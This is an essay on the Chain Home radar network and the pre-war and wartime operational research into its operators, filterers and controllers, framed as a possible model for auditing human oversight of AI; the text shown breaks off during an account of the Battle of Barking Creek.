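# Can the Chain Home Study of Radar Operators Be Used to Audit Human Oversight of AI?

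## What was Chain Home, and what did its operators do?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence rely on people to check its outputs before they take effect, but it is hard to know how often these checks work. British scientists had a comparable problem with the crews of the Chain Home radar network before and during the Second World War, and they dealt with it by studying the crews and the equipment together. Could the same kind of study show where human review of AI fails?

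Chain Home was Britain's first network of coastal early-warning radar stations, in use from the late 1930s. The radar engineer Robert Hanbury Brown counts about 25 stations at the outbreak of war, covering the coast from the north of Scotland to Portsmouth (*Radar Personalities*, The Radar Pages). The stations could only detect aircraft. To direct fighters to them, the Royal Air Force (RAF) also needed a series of people, linked by telephone, who read the radar, merged the readings, decided what they meant and gave orders.

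Scientists from the radar research station at Bawdsey, in Suffolk, began to study this line of people before the war. Their work was an early case of operational research, the scientific study of real operations to help the people who run them improve them. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) quotes Robert Watson-Watt, who led the development of British radar and later wrote that he knew of no earlier work that met his criteria for operational research.

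Such a network would later be called a socio-technical system, meaning one whose results depend jointly on people, organisation and equipment. The idea goes back to Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth's 1951 study of British coal mining, where new machinery came with a division of labour that broke up the miners' small teams, and output was disappointing. Pearl Harbor is a starker example. An American radar set plotted the Japanese aircraft on their way there in 1941, but according to Hanbury Brown the plots never produced a warning because the defenders had no effective system for assessing and reporting them.

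Human oversight of AI is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to prevent harm. In an audit, someone other than the people doing the work systematically checks whether an arrangement does what it is supposed to do.

### At the station

A Chain Home station sent short pulses of radio energy over a broad arc of sea, rather than sweeping it with a rotating beam, and any aircraft in the arc reflected a little of each pulse back. In *The Battle of Britain*, his despatch as head of the RAF's Fighter Command, Dowding (1946) put the average effective range of a station at about 80 miles and added that the main stations failed altogether against aircraft below 1,000 feet. A formation of German bombers crossing the North Sea towards Suffolk in the summer of 1940 at 200 miles an hour would have covered 80 miles in 24 minutes, and everything described below had to happen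 within that time.

The key person at the station was the operator "on the tube", often a member of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. She watched a cathode-ray tube, on which a line of light ran from left to right under a scale marked in miles. An echo made a notch in the line. Scanlan (1993), a former member of the RAF's radar branch, recalls in *Chain Home Radar* that a new echo first appeared as a tiny break in the noise, the flicker that the receiver produced along the line even when the sky was empty. The operator had to decide whether any part of the flicker was an aircraft. Experienced operators became so good at this that they could follow aircraft whose echoes were weaker than the noise. In The Radar Pages' *The Chain Home radar system*, the engineer B. T. Neale attributes this skill to unconscious pattern recognition, but admits that nobody fully understood it.

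Operators also made mistakes. Joy Moore, who plotted radar reports at Inverness in 1944, recalled in *Radar in Scotland* (Brown, 2026) that she sometimes plotted flocks of birds until the stations realised what the echoes were.

Once the operator had an echo, she had to estimate the range, bearing, height and number of the aircraft. She could trust some of these estimates much more than others.

**Range** was the easiest measurement. The line of light started when the pulse left the transmitter, so an echo's position along the line showed the pulse's round-trip time. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second, and an echo from 80 miles away returns in a little under 900 microseconds (millionths of a second). The electronics timed this well. A faint echo took no longer to return than a strong one, and the terrain made little difference. The operator only had to read the notch against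 the scale, and the Air Ministry history says the result was accurate to within one or two miles.

Operators found an aircraft's **bearing** from the strength of its echo rather than the timing. The receiving aerials were fixed, in two sets at right angles to each other, and the aircraft's direction determined how strongly each set picked up the echo. The two signals ran to a goniometer, a device with a rotating coil and a pointer, which mixed them in proportions that changed as the operator turned it. At one setting the signals cancelled, the notch disappeared, and the pointer gave the bearing. Operators looked for this setting because it was easier to pinpoint than the one where the signal was strongest, provided the echo was much stronger than the noise. When the echo was weak, the notch was lost in the flicker across a wide stretch of the dial, so the operator had to search for the strongest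 signal instead and correct the reading by 90 degrees.

Operators had to guard against two other problems. An aircraft behind the station gave the same goniometer reading as one in front, so before taking a bearing the operator switched in reflectors behind the aerials and watched whether the echo grew or shrank. A goniometer setting that cancelled one echo also cancelled every other echo from that direction, so the station could not detect aircraft along whatever bearing the pointer rested on. For this reason, Scanlan recalls, the first rule for operators was to keep the goniometer swinging.

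According to the Air Ministry, the position of an aircraft tracked by only one station could be off by as much as 20 miles because the station's measurement of direction was uncertain. At a range of 80 miles, that is an error of about 14 degrees.

**Height** was worse. The operator switched the goniometer to aerials at two different levels on the receiving towers, 215 and 95 feet up, and again turned it until the notch disappeared. The setting now gave the ratio between the two signals, and the ratio gave the aircraft's angle above the horizon. With the range *R* in miles, the height in feet followed from a formula that Neale gives:

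height = 5280 × (*R* × sin(angle) + *R*² / 10,000)

The second term allows for the curvature of the earth. At 60 miles, an angle of 3 degrees gives a height of about 18,500 feet and an angle of 2 degrees gives about 13,000, so an error of one degree puts the fighters more than 5,000 feet too high or too low.

Errors in angle were hard to avoid. Each aerial received a mixture of waves straight from the aircraft and waves that had bounced off the ground in front of the station. The method therefore assumed flat ground out to about a mile, which many sites did not have. Specialist teams flew aircraft at known heights around each station and worked out corrections for every direction, though the Air Ministry history calls the early height calibration "very inadequate". Beyond about 6 degrees, the same ratio could correspond to more than one height. A station could also report a definite height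 for an aircraft that was too low to measure.

Operators often couldn't get a height reading for a distant aircraft, because the lower aerials picked up too little signal. A skilled operator could still work out its probable height from the range at which it first appeared, because she knew the shape of her station's coverage. Scanlan remembers these estimates as surprisingly accurate.

Operators relied almost entirely on judgement to estimate the **number** of aircraft. Each pulse lasted 20 microseconds, so aircraft less than about two miles apart in range returned overlapping echoes that merged into one notch. The merged notch pulsed as the echoes reinforced and cancelled each other, and an experienced operator guessed the number of aircraft from the rate of this "beat". Operators could also press a button to shorten the pulse briefly to 6 microseconds, which partly separated the echoes.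 Wartime training films, now in the collection of the Imperial War Museums (IWM), took operators from one aircraft to two, three and four, and then to mass formations. Even so, estimates were sometimes wrong by three or four hundred per cent, according to Dowding, who said in the radar's defence that it had not been designed to count large formations.

### Telling and filtering

Early in the war, the station crew converted range and bearing into a position by hand on a gridded plotting board. A teller then telephoned the position to the filter room, where the RAF compared reports from several stations and merged them into one track for each aircraft or formation. In the summer of 1940, nearly all stations reported to a single filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, north-west of London. Passing on positions was called telling, and marking them on a map table was called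 plotting.

At this stage the equipment was a telephone line and a grid. A grid reference of one letter and four digits gave a position to the nearest square kilometre. This was far more precise than the bearing it was based on, and the reference did not show which part of the measurement was weak. The people at either end of the line had to hear and repeat the figures correctly, and they could pass on an error. Moore recalled the panic when she once plotted in the wrong square, which made it look as if the naval base at Scapa Flow was under attack.

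The plotter in the filter room could also use the line to ask the operator for a height or another reading on a doubtful track, or to ask whether she could see something that a neighbouring station had just reported 120 miles off her coast. Knowing where to look gave her a better chance of finding a faint echo, but the two stations' reports were then no longer fully independent.

Our formation was now represented by coloured counters on a large map table, one colour for each station. The counters showed different positions, and a filterer had to work out where the bombers really were. The main technique, which the RAF called range-cutting, was to ignore the bearings as far as possible and use the ranges, which the radar measured more accurately. The table was marked with arcs at ten-mile intervals around each station. If one station put the formation at 60 miles and its neighbour, 30 miles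 up the coast, put it at 50, the formation had to be where the two arcs crossed. The arcs also crossed on the landward side, but the operators had already established that the aircraft were out to sea. In this example, if both ranges were wrong by a mile, the crossing would shift by about four miles at worst, while a poor bearing could put the position off by 20.

The method worked well when there were fairly few aircraft in the sky. When two formations were off the same stretch of coast, each station reported two ranges, and the arcs could cross at four points out to sea, only two of which marked real aircraft positions. The filterer had to fall back on the bearings to choose between them. Errors in direction finding, which did little harm on a quiet day, therefore became more serious as traffic grew.

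Filterers had no equivalent of the range cut for heights or numbers of aircraft. If one station reported one aircraft and another reported three, the rule was to believe the larger figure. For heights, the filterer weighed each station's report by what he knew of its habits. Early in the war, the evidence on a lone Dornier bomber off Lincolnshire was contradictory, and at least one station had read its height directly as 5,000 feet. A scientist on duty in the filter room settled on 18,000 feet, and the fighters found the bomber at that height.

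When the filterer was satisfied, he laid an arrow on the table, and its tip became the official position. If he relied on only the first two or three counters, he might send fighters to the wrong place, but waiting for each further report took time, and bombers flying at 200 miles an hour covered more than three miles every minute. The operations rooms received the arrow's position but not the disagreeing counters underneath, so everyone further along had difficulty telling whether an arrow was wrong.

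The filter room also had to decide whether aircraft were hostile, which Dowding thought was its most difficult and most important task. The plain echo of a returning British bomber looked like that of a German one. Staff marked each new track with an X, for unidentified, and changed this to H for hostile or F for friendly once they were sure. They relied mostly on information from sources other than radar. Liaison officers from the RAF's bomber and coastal commands sat in the room with details of British flights. During 1940 more British aircraft also received a device that altered their echo in a recognisable way.

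### The controller's order

Tellers passed the filtered track, now marked hostile, to several operations rooms at once, where plotters rebuilt it on their own map tables. They used counters in three colours, one for each five-minute period, and removed each counter after 15 minutes. A formation flying at 200 miles an hour moves 50 miles in that time, so an old counter on a crowded table could easily look like a second raid.

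Dowding divided the decisions among three levels because he thought it impossible to direct every fight from headquarters. His headquarters identified each raid and, where there was doubt, decided which of the regional Groups should deal with it. The Group commander chose the Sector (a smaller area within the Group) and the number of fighters to send. The Sector commander picked the units and steered them.

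The Sector commander had to know where his fighters were to steer them, but Chain Home faced out to sea and could not track them over land. In most Sectors, selected fighters sent an automatic radio signal for 15 seconds in every minute, and ground stations took bearings on it. Newer Sectors lacked these stations and had to work out the fighters' position from the speed and course they had ordered, which was adequate only if the wind estimate was correct. If the bombers crossed the coast, the Observer Corps took over tracking them, watching and listening from posts on the ground.

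With both tracks on the table, the controller judged where they would meet and radioed the pilots in a short code. "Scramble" told them to take off, "Vector 230" told them to fly on a course of 230 degrees, and "Angels" followed by a number gave the height in thousands of feet. That height was based on the goniometer reading at the coast, as the filterer had amended it. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* notes that mistaken heights and strengths occasionally put British pilots in danger.

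By day, in reasonably clear weather, the order only had to bring the fighters close enough to see the bombers for themselves, which it did, in Dowding's words, on "a good percentage of occasions". At night, or against single aircraft in cloud, the same information was usually too coarse for that. When the fighter leader saw the enemy, he called "Tally ho", and instructions from the ground stopped.

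## Did Rowe study the operators in 1937?

Scientists helped to design most of the arrangements that linked the radar operator to the fighter pilot. Short histories usually trace this work to A. P. Rowe, the superintendent of the Bawdsey research station, who is said to have set out in 1937 to analyse how Chain Home worked. In this account, he first studied the equipment and the telephone network, then the operators' behaviour, and found limitations that nobody had suspected.

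This account gets Rowe's job wrong and leaves out the people who did the work. The error matters to anyone who wants to copy the method, because several teams, not one man, studied different parts of the system over about three years.

### Before Rowe took charge

Rowe came to radar through the Air Ministry, where in 1934 he worked for Harry Wimperis, the director of scientific research. Merrill, a retired naval engineer writing in *The Submarine Review*, reports that the two men searched the ministry's records and found fewer than fifty documents on air defence among thousands. Wimperis then proposed a committee of scientists to study the subject. Henry Tizard, a chemist and former pilot, chaired it, and Rowe became its secretary.

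The committee backed Watson-Watt's first radar experiments, so Rowe knew the project from the start, but Watson-Watt ran the station at Bawdsey. According to the Air Ministry history, the radar programme grew so fast in 1937 and early 1938 that Watson-Watt was often away, and the ministry made Rowe his deputy. Rowe did not become superintendent until Watson-Watt moved to a new directorate in June 1938, or in May 1938 according to Purbeck Radar, a website on wartime radar.

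By then, scientists had already been studying air defence operations at Biggin Hill, an RAF airfield south of London. In 1936, at Tizard's instigation, a small team of RAF officers and one scientist, B. G. Dickins, began to work out how fighters could intercept bombers that radar had detected. Their trials lasted between eighteen months and two years. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026), an essay on the civilian scientists, describes how Tizard and other experts had the RAF try each step several times to find the most efficient method.

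Tizard also gave the controllers a rule for choosing the fighters' course, which became known as the "Tizzy angle". If the bombers' course is at 40 degrees to the straight line between them and the fighters, the fighters should also set off at 40 degrees to that line, on the same side. The two courses and the line then form an isosceles triangle, and aircraft flying at equal speeds reach its tip at the same moment. Fighters that are faster than the bombers arrive early and can wait.

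Cortes writes that by the end of 1936 the trials had convinced the RAF that it could intercept 90 per cent of daylight raids, as long as the bombers kept to a constant height. In the 1934 air exercise, fighters had intercepted only two in five attacking aircraft. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because bombers in a real raid could change height. Merrill says that the 1936 experiments used simulated radar data. If so, no radar operator could have misread an echo. The Biggin Hill trials are good evidence that operational research began in 1936 and that Tizard prompted it, but they tested controllers and pilots rather than radar operators.

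Real operators had their first exercise that same year, and it began badly. Hanbury Brown was one of three on duty at Bawdsey when flying boats from Felixstowe played the part of an invading force. He recalls on The Radar Pages that he could see no echoes, with the Secretary of State for Air looking over his shoulder, until everyone in the room heard the engines. The transmitter was producing too little power, and once the engineers corrected this, the station did much better over the next few days.

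Reporting went wrong for a different reason. The plan was to send each aircraft's position by telephone line to a device at Fighter Command, which would show it as a point of light on a screen overlaid with a map. The device was so unreliable that the staff soon abandoned it and telephoned the results instead. A stronger transmitter would not have fixed this. Watson-Watt had always regarded reporting as part of the air defence system, and in 1937, according to Hanbury Brown, he set up a group at Bawdsey to work on it with the RAF. This group developed the filter room.

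A study seems to have taken place at Bawdsey in 1937, and it dealt with people and communications as well as equipment. But Hanbury Brown, who had worked there, credits Watson-Watt with starting it and does not mention Rowe. He was writing well after the war, so his date may be slightly wrong. The study also had very little of Chain Home to examine. The 1937 air exercise used three stations, and the order for twenty more came only that August.

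### The teams of 1938 and 1939

Five stations in south-east England took part in the air exercises of summer 1938. Merrill says that the results fell short of expectations, and that Rowe at once proposed and began a crash programme of research into the system's operational side rather than its technical side. This account of Rowe's role is more believable than the usual story about 1937, because he was now in charge. But Merrill is a weak source, because the same essay repeats the 1937 story without trying to reconcile the two.

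The Air Ministry history gives better support for 1938. It describes a small team at Bawdsey, led by E. C. Williams, who were working at the time of the exercises on how to assess the stations' reports and pass them on quickly. The work required them to judge how skilled the radar operators were. This is the closest match in these accounts to the study usually credited to Rowe. Williams's team assessed the operators while analysing errors in the stations' reports, rather than after finishing with the equipment, so the order of events also differs from the usual story.

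Rowe sent a second team, G. A. Roberts, I. H. Cole and J. Woodforde, to the operations rooms of the fighter Groups to watch the controllers use radar information. The RAF adopted most of their recommendations at once. By the outbreak of war, Woodforde was working on operations-room equipment and Cole on new techniques for controlling fighters during an interception. Roberts had moved far from electrical circuits and was studying the procedures of the whole reporting and control system and the relationships between its stages.

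Rowe also agreed informally with Squadron Leader R. G. Hart, who ran the radar stations, that a few scientists would stay in the south if war forced Bawdsey to evacuate. Both teams were at Fighter Command's headquarters when war broke out, and Harold Larnder took charge of them. Larnder had been the specialist in high-powered transmitters at Bawdsey, so his main contribution to operational research came after the pre-war studies. According to an obituary, he spent a night in May 1940 drawing the graphs that helped Dowding persuade Churchill not to send ten more fighter squadrons to France.

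The main events from the opening of Bawdsey to 1941 were as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1936 | The Bawdsey research station opens under Watson-Watt. | Air Ministry |
| 1936 | The Biggin Hill trials begin. | Air Ministry |
| 1936 | Reporting fails in the first air exercise with radar. | The Radar Pages |
| 1937 | Watson-Watt sets up a group at Bawdsey to work on reporting. | The Radar Pages |
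| May or June 1938 | Rowe succeeds Watson-Watt as superintendent. | Purbeck Radar; Air Ministry |
| Summer 1938 | Five stations take part in the air exercises while Williams's team studies telling, plotting and filtering. | Air Ministry |
| Summer 1939 | Williams's team goes to Stanmore to observe the filter room's first major test in the RAF's hands. | Air Ministry |
| September 1939 | Larnder leads the combined teams at Stanmore. | Air Ministry |
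| February 1940 | The teams become the Stanmore Research Section. | Air Ministry |
| September 1940 | The physicist Patrick Blackett forms a research group at Anti-Aircraft Command. | Air Ministry |
| June 1941 | The Stanmore section becomes the Operational Research Section of Fighter Command, and Coastal Command forms its own section under Blackett. | Air Ministry |

### Who named it, and when?

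Much of the confusion about Rowe comes from a separate dispute over when the term "operational research" originated. Historians and professional bodies have dated it to 1937, 1938 and 1940.

The case for 1937 rests largely on Williams, who spoke in December 1967 at a meeting at the Royal Society in London to celebrate thirty years of the term "operational research". According to Keys (1991) in *The Beginnings of Operational Research*, Williams said that the name dated from 1937 but that the activity was at least a year older. His account carries weight because he had led one of the teams, but he gave it thirty years later, at a celebration that took 1937 as its starting point. His remark about the activity agrees well with the date of the Biggin Hill trials. The mathematician Chris Christensen, reviewing a book by Stephen Budiansky, quotes a passage that also gives 1937 and names Rowe as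 the inventor of the term.

According to the Air Ministry history, the term was first used at the 1938 exercises, for the work of Williams's own team. The historian was evidently not certain who coined it, writing that it "would appear" to have originated with Rowe. The preface lists the main sources as Air Staff files and accounts that the research sections prepared after the war, and the passage on the term cites no document from 1938. A dated paper from Bawdsey that used the term would be better evidence than any of these recollections.

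The OR Society, the British professional body for operational research, has published two dates for the term's origin. Its *History of OR* says that Rowe coined the term in 1940, while another of its pages tentatively gives 1938 and doesn't say who coined it. INFORMS, the American professional body, has also published conflicting dates. *The Origins of OR* places the first use during the war, but the historian William Thomas, writing in INFORMS's magazine, says that all serious accounts place it just before the war (OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015)). Thomas is probably right, because a date of 1940 would mean that both Williams and the Air Ministry had wrongly dated the term to before the war.

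Official names are little help here. Larnder's obituarist writes that Rowe gave the title "operational research" to the scientists he moved to Fighter Command. Roberts's team became the "Operational System Research Section" in 1939, which is close, but the combined section was called the Radar Research Section for its first months and did not have "operational research" in its name until June 1941.

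Watson-Watt claimed that he had named the discipline himself. Hanbury Brown remembers that he always took credit for having "invented" the use of women as radar operators, and that in 1951, at a hearing on awards to inventors, a judge interrupted to ask whether he was claiming to have "invented women". This is not a reason to dismiss his claim about the term, but how likely it is to be true depends on the year. If the name dates from 1937, it arose while Watson-Watt was superintendent and had just set up the reporting group. If it dates from the exercises of 1938, Rowe had taken over, and Rowe's claim is stronger. The usual story has Rowe as superintendent in 1937, which cannot be right.

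Some historians have avoided looking for a single founder. Larnder's *The Origin of Operational Research* (1984) presents the subject as the outcome of a series of events before and during the war. McCloskey's *The Beginnings of Operations Research* (1987) traces "scattered beginnings" back to the First World War, when, as the Air Ministry history also notes, the British Admiralty consulted Ernest Rutherford and other scientists about German submarines. The work at Bawdsey also seems to have come about through a series of events rather than through a single founder.

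### What Rowe can take credit for

Rowe probably coined the term, though the evidence is thin. He has a good claim to have organised the work from mid-1938. He sent scientists into the operations rooms and arranged for some of them to stay near Fighter Command in wartime. Purbeck Radar also credits him with the "Sunday Soviets", regular informal meetings at which commanders, scientists and manufacturers discussed operational problems. This was important management work, since the scientists could not have studied the RAF's controllers unless someone sent them. But none of these accounts describes Rowe himself assessing an operator.

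Williams and his team, not Rowe, studied the operators, and Roberts, Cole and Woodforde studied the controllers. Tizard and Dickins have the best claim to the earliest work, at Biggin Hill, and Watson-Watt has the best claim to having made reporting a subject of research at Bawdsey.

Watson-Watt's group of 1937 and Williams's team of 1938 may well have been the same people, since Hanbury Brown and the Air Ministry both describe the development of the filter room. If so, the usual story has roughly the right year for the start of the research but the wrong man. Rowe may also have influenced the work as deputy superintendent, but the Air Ministry history does not date his appointment. It also does not make clear whether Roberts's team made its recommendations during the 1938 or 1939 exercises.

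## What did studying the operators reveal that testing the radar did not?

The scientists mainly found that people were mishandling measurements that the radar had made about as well as it could. They also found equipment that worked badly and people unsuited to their jobs. The hardest faults to spot were mismatches between the equipment and the people using it. In those cases the equipment performed as designed and the crews did as they were told, but the fighters could still end up in the wrong place.

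Engineers who tested the equipment without studying how crews used it would have found some of these faults and missed others.

### Faults of the equipment

Before the war, Williams's team at Bawdsey arranged many test flights and filtered the stations' reports of them. The team then redrew the tracks on paper and worked out how far off the stations' bearings were. According to the Air Ministry history, the bearings were so erratic that the team settled on range-cutting as the best basic method of fixing a position.

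How much this helped depended on geometry. Suppose two stations are *d* miles apart on a straight coast and measure ranges *r*₁ and *r*₂ to the same aircraft. The two range circles cross at a point *x* miles along the coast from the first station and *y* miles out to sea:

*x* = (*r*₁² − *r*₂² + *d*²) / 2*d*

*y* = √(*r*₁² − *x*²)

If two stations are 30 miles apart and the bombers are 60 miles from one and 50 miles from the other, *x* is about 33 miles and *y* is about 50 miles.

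Small range errors move the crossing, and they move it furthest when one range is too long and the other too short. For an aircraft at the same range *R* from two stations *d* miles apart, errors of *e* miles in opposite directions shift the crossing along the coast by 2*eR*/*d*. The shift caused by a bad bearing also grows in proportion to *R*, so the two methods are easy to compare. With stations 30 miles apart, range errors of one mile shift the position as much as a bearing error of just under 4 degrees, and range errors of two miles as much as a bearing error of just under 8.

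According to the history's figures, bearing errors were usually about 7 or 14 degrees at a range of 80 miles. Range-cutting was therefore usually much more accurate, but at its worst it was no more accurate than a bearing with the smaller of these errors. It also failed for aircraft close to the line between the stations, where the range circles barely cross.

Engineers could have measured the bearing errors with the same test flights. They would probably have responded by trying to improve the direction finding, which takes time. Williams's team also had to work out how to filter the reports, so it had a reason to ask what a filterer should do with a bad bearing and a good range.

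Starting with the raid on the Firth of Forth in October 1939, the scientists analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. Aircraft attacking lightships off the Wash, on the east coast, escaped interception because the chain could not detect low-flying aircraft there and the operators had no regular procedure for searching. Engineers could have predicted the gap in cover from the shape of the aerials' beams, but they would have had to watch the operators to notice the irregular searching.

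Early in the war the stations also suffered random breakdowns. The scientists persuaded Fighter Command to take every station off the air for an hour a day for maintenance, arguing that this would prevent enough breakdowns to more than make up for the lost cover. The maintenance could be worthwhile even if it prevented less than an hour of breakdowns a day, because commanders could choose a quiet hour for it, while a breakdown might come in the middle of a raid. A good maintenance engineer would probably have asked for the same thing. The harder part was convincing commanders to accept a deliberate gap in the radar cover, and the history describes this as one of the section's earliest interventions in staff policy.

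Calibration was more clearly an engineer's problem. At the end of 1940 the scientists introduced a uniform system for calibrating the stations. They insisted on a thorough check of each station first, since a later repair to the aerial feed lines would waste the calibration work.

The scientists also tested Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the device that altered a British aircraft's echo so that operators could recognise it. In July 1941 they chose times when they knew every aircraft in the area was friendly and carried a set that was supposed to be working. They counted the aircraft visible at each Chain Home station and then the IFF responses. Only 73 per cent of the aircraft responded, and according to the history even this figure was "almost certainly flattering". Operators could therefore have mistaken more than a quarter of British aircraft for German ones.

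Bench tests could not have produced this figure, because it depended on how the sets performed in flight and what operators could make out on the tube. An IFF set took 6 or 12 seconds to sweep through a band of wavelengths, so the response was not always visible. The scientists later helped with trials of a new version in December 1941 and warned the Chief Signals Officer of several weaknesses. These predictions "proved only too true".

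### Faults of the people

While analysing the test flights, Williams's team had to judge how good the radar operators were. RAF observers who had watched the tube for two or three hours a day over six months proved more competent than the scientists, who knew the equipment better but had spent less time operating it. Testing the radar with scientists at the tube would therefore have made the RAF's system look worse than it was.

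The history gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. Practice is the more likely explanation, since the RAF observers had spent several hundred hours at the tube, but they may also have had more natural talent for the work.

During the war, scientists on duty in the filter room watched for any decline in a station's reports and tried to work out whether the crew was operating the station badly or the station had a permanent defect. Neither an engineer who measured only the equipment nor an instructor who watched only the crew could have determined which it was.

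The filterers were a bigger worry. The first ones were non-commissioned officers (NCOs) who had trained as wireless operators, and by early 1940 Fighter Command was increasingly dissatisfied with their work. The scientists thought rank was part of the trouble. A filterer had to challenge station crews and plotters when their reports looked wrong, and an NCO lacked the authority to do it. They recommended that filterers be officers, and the RAF agreed after some discussion.

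This created a new problem, because the RAF's selection centre at Uxbridge had only a vague idea of what a filterer needed and believed stockbrokers were the best candidates. In the history's words, these recruits made "officers of high, but not the right calibre". The scientists worked with the Cambridge Psychological Laboratory to devise tests of intelligence, character and attainment for choosing recruits. In mid-1941 they also had more radar theory added to the filterers' course, and taught that part of the first new course themselves.

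A technical review would have missed all of this, but it is hard to tell which change helped most. The early filterers had low rank and little training, and the RAF changed their rank, selection and training within about two years. The history does not compare the quality of filtering before and after these changes.

The plotters' training had a similar gap. In 1941 the scientists rebuilt the course at Leighton Buzzard to teach plotters both their own task and how Fighter Command's whole system worked. A plotter who knows why a filterer needs a second height reading is more likely to ask the station for one.

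### Faults of fit

At the end of 1939, the RAF began adding a new type of station, Chain Home Low, to detect low-flying aircraft. The stations' rotating aerials gave much better bearings, but for many months their ranges were erratic. Filterers, who were used to trusting ranges and ignoring bearings, now had to do nearly the opposite for some of the counters on the table. The scientists developed a way to combine the two kinds of report, taught it to the filterers, and sometimes did the filtering themselves. A technical review might have counted the new stations simply as an improvement in direction finding.

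Heights were the filter room's most serious problem for a long time. A station could not measure the height of an aircraft less than about 1½ degrees above the horizon. For an aircraft 50 miles away, this limit is about 8,000 feet. If a bomber at that distance was flying lower, the correct report was "below 8,000 feet", but stations quite often gave a definite height instead. Better calibration reduced these false readings but could not eliminate them.

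The scientists responded by teaching the filterers some elementary probability. An example with invented numbers shows why this was useful. Suppose that, of 100 aircraft off a certain stretch of coast, 90 are flying too low to measure. The station wrongly gives a definite height for one in five of these, and correctly gives one for nine of the ten high aircraft. It has handled 81 of the 100 aircraft correctly, but 18 of its 27 definite heights are false. A filterer therefore needs to know how high aircraft usually fly in that area as well as how accurate the station is.

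The scientists also devised methods for rejecting obviously bad readings, and they stood beside the filterers and gave them heights. The Dornier off Lincolnshire was one of their successes. But the history does not record how often the scientists chose the wrong height, and histories are more likely to include successful interceptions. Engineers eventually fixed part of the problem by adding a lower pair of aerials, which helped resolve readings that could mean two different heights.

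Operators' estimates of the number of aircraft never became satisfactory. The scientists and filter officers checked them when they could with the Observer Corps or, for friendly formations, with the airfields the aircraft came from. They found out how wrong the estimates were but could do little to improve them beyond giving operators more experience.

Mass raids caused a different kind of failure in the late summer of 1940, when they sometimes brought more aircraft than the chain could report. F. L. Sawyer, L. G. H. Huxley and Williams looked for the weakest links by testing how much traffic the radar operators, tellers, plotters and others could handle. Scientists in the filter room made observations at the same time.

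Such a test is useful because a chain of people can work only as fast as its slowest member. Suppose an operator can measure six positions a minute but the teller can pass on only four. After five minutes, ten positions are waiting. If the teller takes them in order, the next position the operator measures will wait two and a half minutes. In that time, a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about eight miles. A more sensitive radar would make the queue longer. These numbers are invented, because the history does not give the capacities that Sawyer, Huxley and Williams measured or identify the slowest member.

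Their report proposed several changes, including dividing the filtering among several rooms. This had already begun in northern Scotland and the west of England, but the scientists had to persuade the RAF to divide the rest of the chain, from Aberdeen to the Isle of Wight. The division was awkward to arrange because half a dozen stations near a boundary might detect aircraft on both sides of it, and the telephone lines needed rerouting. The report also proposed a special way of reporting mass raids.

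Another proposal was a console where a specially trained officer would supervise the reports leaving each station. The officer would have a copy of the operator's display, with a sheet of paper moving steadily across it to record how each aircraft's range changed. An aircraft flying straight towards the station at a constant speed would draw a straight sloping line, while one passing in front of the station would draw a curve that flattened at its nearest point. When two formations reached the same range, their echoes merged into one notch on the display, and the operator could easily confuse them when they separated again. On the paper, the supervisor could follow each formation's line past the point where the two crossed.

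The first console was ready for trial at the Dunkirk station in Kent later that year. The scientists helped write instructions for every crew member and brought the equipment's designers and users together in conferences. Plotters visited the radar stations and later swapped jobs with operators for a time. Engineers might well have noticed the merging echoes, but a study of the radar alone would not have measured how fast tellers and plotters could work.

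Later work on night fighting provides some of the figures missing here. In 1940 the RAF introduced a new kind of radar station to guide night fighters to individual bombers. Each station could direct only three or four engagements an hour, but about 15 bombers were arriving every hour. The solution was to have two controllers each handle two interceptions at once, while a third controller and assistants took over identification, target selection and liaison. If each engagement took as long as before, this would raise capacity to 12 to 16 engagements an hour, largely by reorganising the work.

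**Telling** was also unreliable early in the war, when much of the information about enemy aircraft reached the operations rooms in a "largely unintelligible form". An engineer could have tested the telephone lines without finding this problem. The scientists constantly checked telling and plotting, and devised a simpler method of telling that wasted no time and made mistakes easier to avoid.

Staff in the operations rooms then had to read the information from a map table, often under difficult conditions. The Cambridge psychologists tested how quickly people could read map grids, and designed new arrows, letters and numbers that staff could read safely from as far away as possible. The scientists also recommended changing the colour and design of the plotting counters. Fighter Command accepted the changes in principle but never made them, because it already had so many of the old counters.

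Roberts's analysis of the 1939 exercises exposed a fault that was harder to see because it occurred between rooms. A raid needed to keep the same reference number throughout its flight, but staff were likely to lose track of it when the raid passed from one part of the system to another. Roberts had the RAF create a new post, the Raid Intelligence Officer, to take over identifying tracks.

This did not fix the wider problem of handing over raids. Ray (1992), in *'Dowding should go'*, a thesis on the leadership of Fighter Command, describes a conference, held after the same exercises, on how Groups and Sectors should pass raids to each other. Ray concludes that the RAF did not adequately solve the problem then or a year later. He traces the problem partly to Dowding's failure to plan fully for how the Groups would work together, a failure that only a commander could put right.

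Sometimes the information was good enough, but nobody had considered who else could use it. During the first months of the war, German aircraft regularly laid mines off the Thames estuary, flying below 2,000 feet. A scientist in the filter room noticed that the points where their tracks faded might show where the mines were, and told the naval liaison officer in the next room. The Admiralty acted promptly and got immediate results. The tracks were far from a perfect guide to the mines, but the navy soon wanted them regularly.

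The scientists sometimes concluded that a problem required new equipment, not just changes in how people worked. When Fighter Command began sending large numbers of fighters over France, they examined whether the filter room could supply the information needed to direct them. They recommended better filterers and separate telephone lines, but soon concluded that the filter room would always be too slow and inaccurate for this purpose. They proposed a new type of radar station instead, and an experimental one was working by June 1942.

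### Two failures that limit the claim

In the 1936 air exercise, the operators at Bawdsey saw no echoes in time because the transmitter's power was too low. Hanbury Brown, one of them, writes on The Radar Pages that "a good sound locator would have done better". Someone studying the operators might have concluded that they lacked skill. The fault required only a technical review, and a study of the operators might have delayed the repair.

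The friendly-fire incident known as the Battle of Barking Creek is more awkward for the scientists, because it happened after Williams's and Roberts's teams had worked on the air exercises. The best account is *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020), which is based on squadron records and recently released files.

At about 6.15 on the foggy morning of 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, a searchlight crew on Mersea Island in Essex heard an unidentified aircraft. A squadron of Hurricane fighters took off from North Weald, north-east of London, to investigate. The Chain Home station at Canewdon, near Southend, then detected the Hurricanes behind it. The electronic block that should have suppressed echoes from inland had failed, so the Hurricanes looked like a raid approaching from the east.

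When a fighter flies towards the coast from inland, its range shrinks just as an approaching bomber's would. Range-cutting does not distinguish them, because the range circles from two stations cross inland as well as out to sea.

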